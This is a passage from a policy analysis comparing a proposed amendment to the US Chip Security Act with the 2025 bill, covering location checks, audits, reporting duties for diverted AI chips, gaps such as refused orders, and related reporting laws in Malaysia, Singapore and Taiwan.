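But that power is optional too. The amendment lets the department that Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed for failing to list Megaspeed decide whether to require the record or the reporting. The department's secretary could require neither and still comply with the law by requiring an occasional audit.

The amendment would accept audits and attestations, among other checks. In an audit, someone visits the approved site and counts the chips. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" visits, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The Information's report about DeepSeek described chips that were sent to China after passing an inspection. Commerce could fix this in its rule by requiring visits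 at short notice.

An attestation is a company's own statement that it can account for all its chips. It must come from an American company, its subsidiary or another party that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This suits a large cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia, but wouldn't help a server vendor like Supermicro, which gives up control when it sells the machine.

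The deadlines are long. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and finish them by the end of that year. Stronger checks could come as late as the end of 2030. The 2025 bill would have required both location checks and reporting by the end of June 2027.

The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or hardware changes, which answers some of the industry's objections. The basic requirement has weakened too, from checks "to the maximum extent practicable" in the version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, to checks "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations in June.

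Commerce could use the waiver only if it found that the checks unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. Rising sales by Huawei alone would not be enough. Commerce would also have to give Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

Neither version was law in early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Rehman wrote in November that negotiators were still working on the chip provisions and that the final text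 was due in December. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee had received the Senate bill, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support makes some version more likely to pass, but lawmakers were still trying to get the measures into the final package.

### What would still go unreported

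Suppose an engineer from the server vendor visits the Malaysian data centre to replace a fan and finds 30 of the 200 servers missing. Under the 2025 bill, a vendor with a licence would then have credible information and have to report it "promptly". That is vaguer than the 24 hours that EU law gives sellers of explosives precursors, but a vendor that waited a month would struggle to defend the delay.

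Under the amendment, the vendor's duty would depend on Commerce's rule. If Commerce relied on yearly audits and required a report only after a failed one, the vendor might not have to pass on what its engineer saw. The existing duty to correct earlier statements could still apply, but only if the vendor had told BIS where the servers were going.

The amendment's trigger works better when nobody visits the customer. A vendor that never sends an engineer may never obtain credible information, so the 2025 bill gives a nervous company a reason to stay away. Under the amendment, a chip that stopped answering its location check, and was not repaired in the time allowed, would trigger a report whether or not anyone was suspicious. In the earlier example of 1,000 units, BIS would get about 60 reports, and one in six would involve a real diversion. The other 50 or so would be a manageable number of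 false alarms, and no sales manager would have to decide whether to accuse a customer.

But this trigger covers only illegal diversion to a destination of concern (a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce adds). If the 30 servers had moved to a warehouse in Thailand and still responded from there, the check could succeed and nobody would have to report anything. The 2025 bill would cover that move, because the servers would no longer be at the address in the application. A supplier's warning is most useful while the servers are in a third-country warehouse, since officials may still be able to reach them before they go to China.

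Neither text clearly covers remote use. The amendment directs Commerce to study ways to detect whether chips have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion. The 2025 bill refers to diversion to a different user, which might include an undisclosed tenant, though a court could read "user" as the company that runs the data centre. For now, the November rule is the main protection against undisclosed tenants, and it depends on the operator's honesty.

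The largest gap is that neither version would make a supplier report an enquiry or an order it refused, because both deal with chips that have left the United States. The company whose controls reportedly stopped the order for 750 servers in October 2023 would have had no duty to report it under either version, and the buyers could have tried another vendor the next day. A drug distributor would have had to report a similar order. Congress could close this gap by adding a clause that requires suppliers to report any large order for AI chips that they refuse because they doubt the end user.

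Neither version protects companies that report in good faith from lawsuits or from scrutiny of their own sales. The amendment applies the confidentiality provisions of existing export law to what suppliers submit. That should reassure distributors worried about competitors, but it doesn't protect them from prosecutors.

### Duties in Asia

Local resellers answer first to their own governments, which ask different things of them.

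Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Under the same law, a company that knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. This is closer to a duty to report suspicious orders than anything in the Chip Security Act. However, the duty falls on the company that plans to ship the goods, which in a smuggling case may well be the smuggler. The rules also apply to shipments, so a data centre near Kuala Lumpur can rent its chips to a Chinese developer without a permit. And the notice goes to Malaysian officials, who may not share it with Washington.

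Singapore was still reviewing the new US rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Its law against money laundering was not written for chips, but it imposes a broad reporting duty. Anyone whose business gives them reasonable grounds to suspect that property is linked to serious crime must tell the police's Suspicious Transaction Reporting Office. Singapore prosecutors treat lying to a server supplier about the end user as fraud, so a distributor that suspects such a lie may already have to report it. Suspecting only that a customer is breaking a US export rule might not trigger this duty.

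Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted parties in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply either of them with controlled goods. That would stop an honest seller from supplying Huawei if Huawei ordered under its own name. It doesn't require a Taiwanese distributor to warn anyone if a customer mentions that the goods are going somewhere other than the stated destination, as Roc-Master did to Heli-Ocean.
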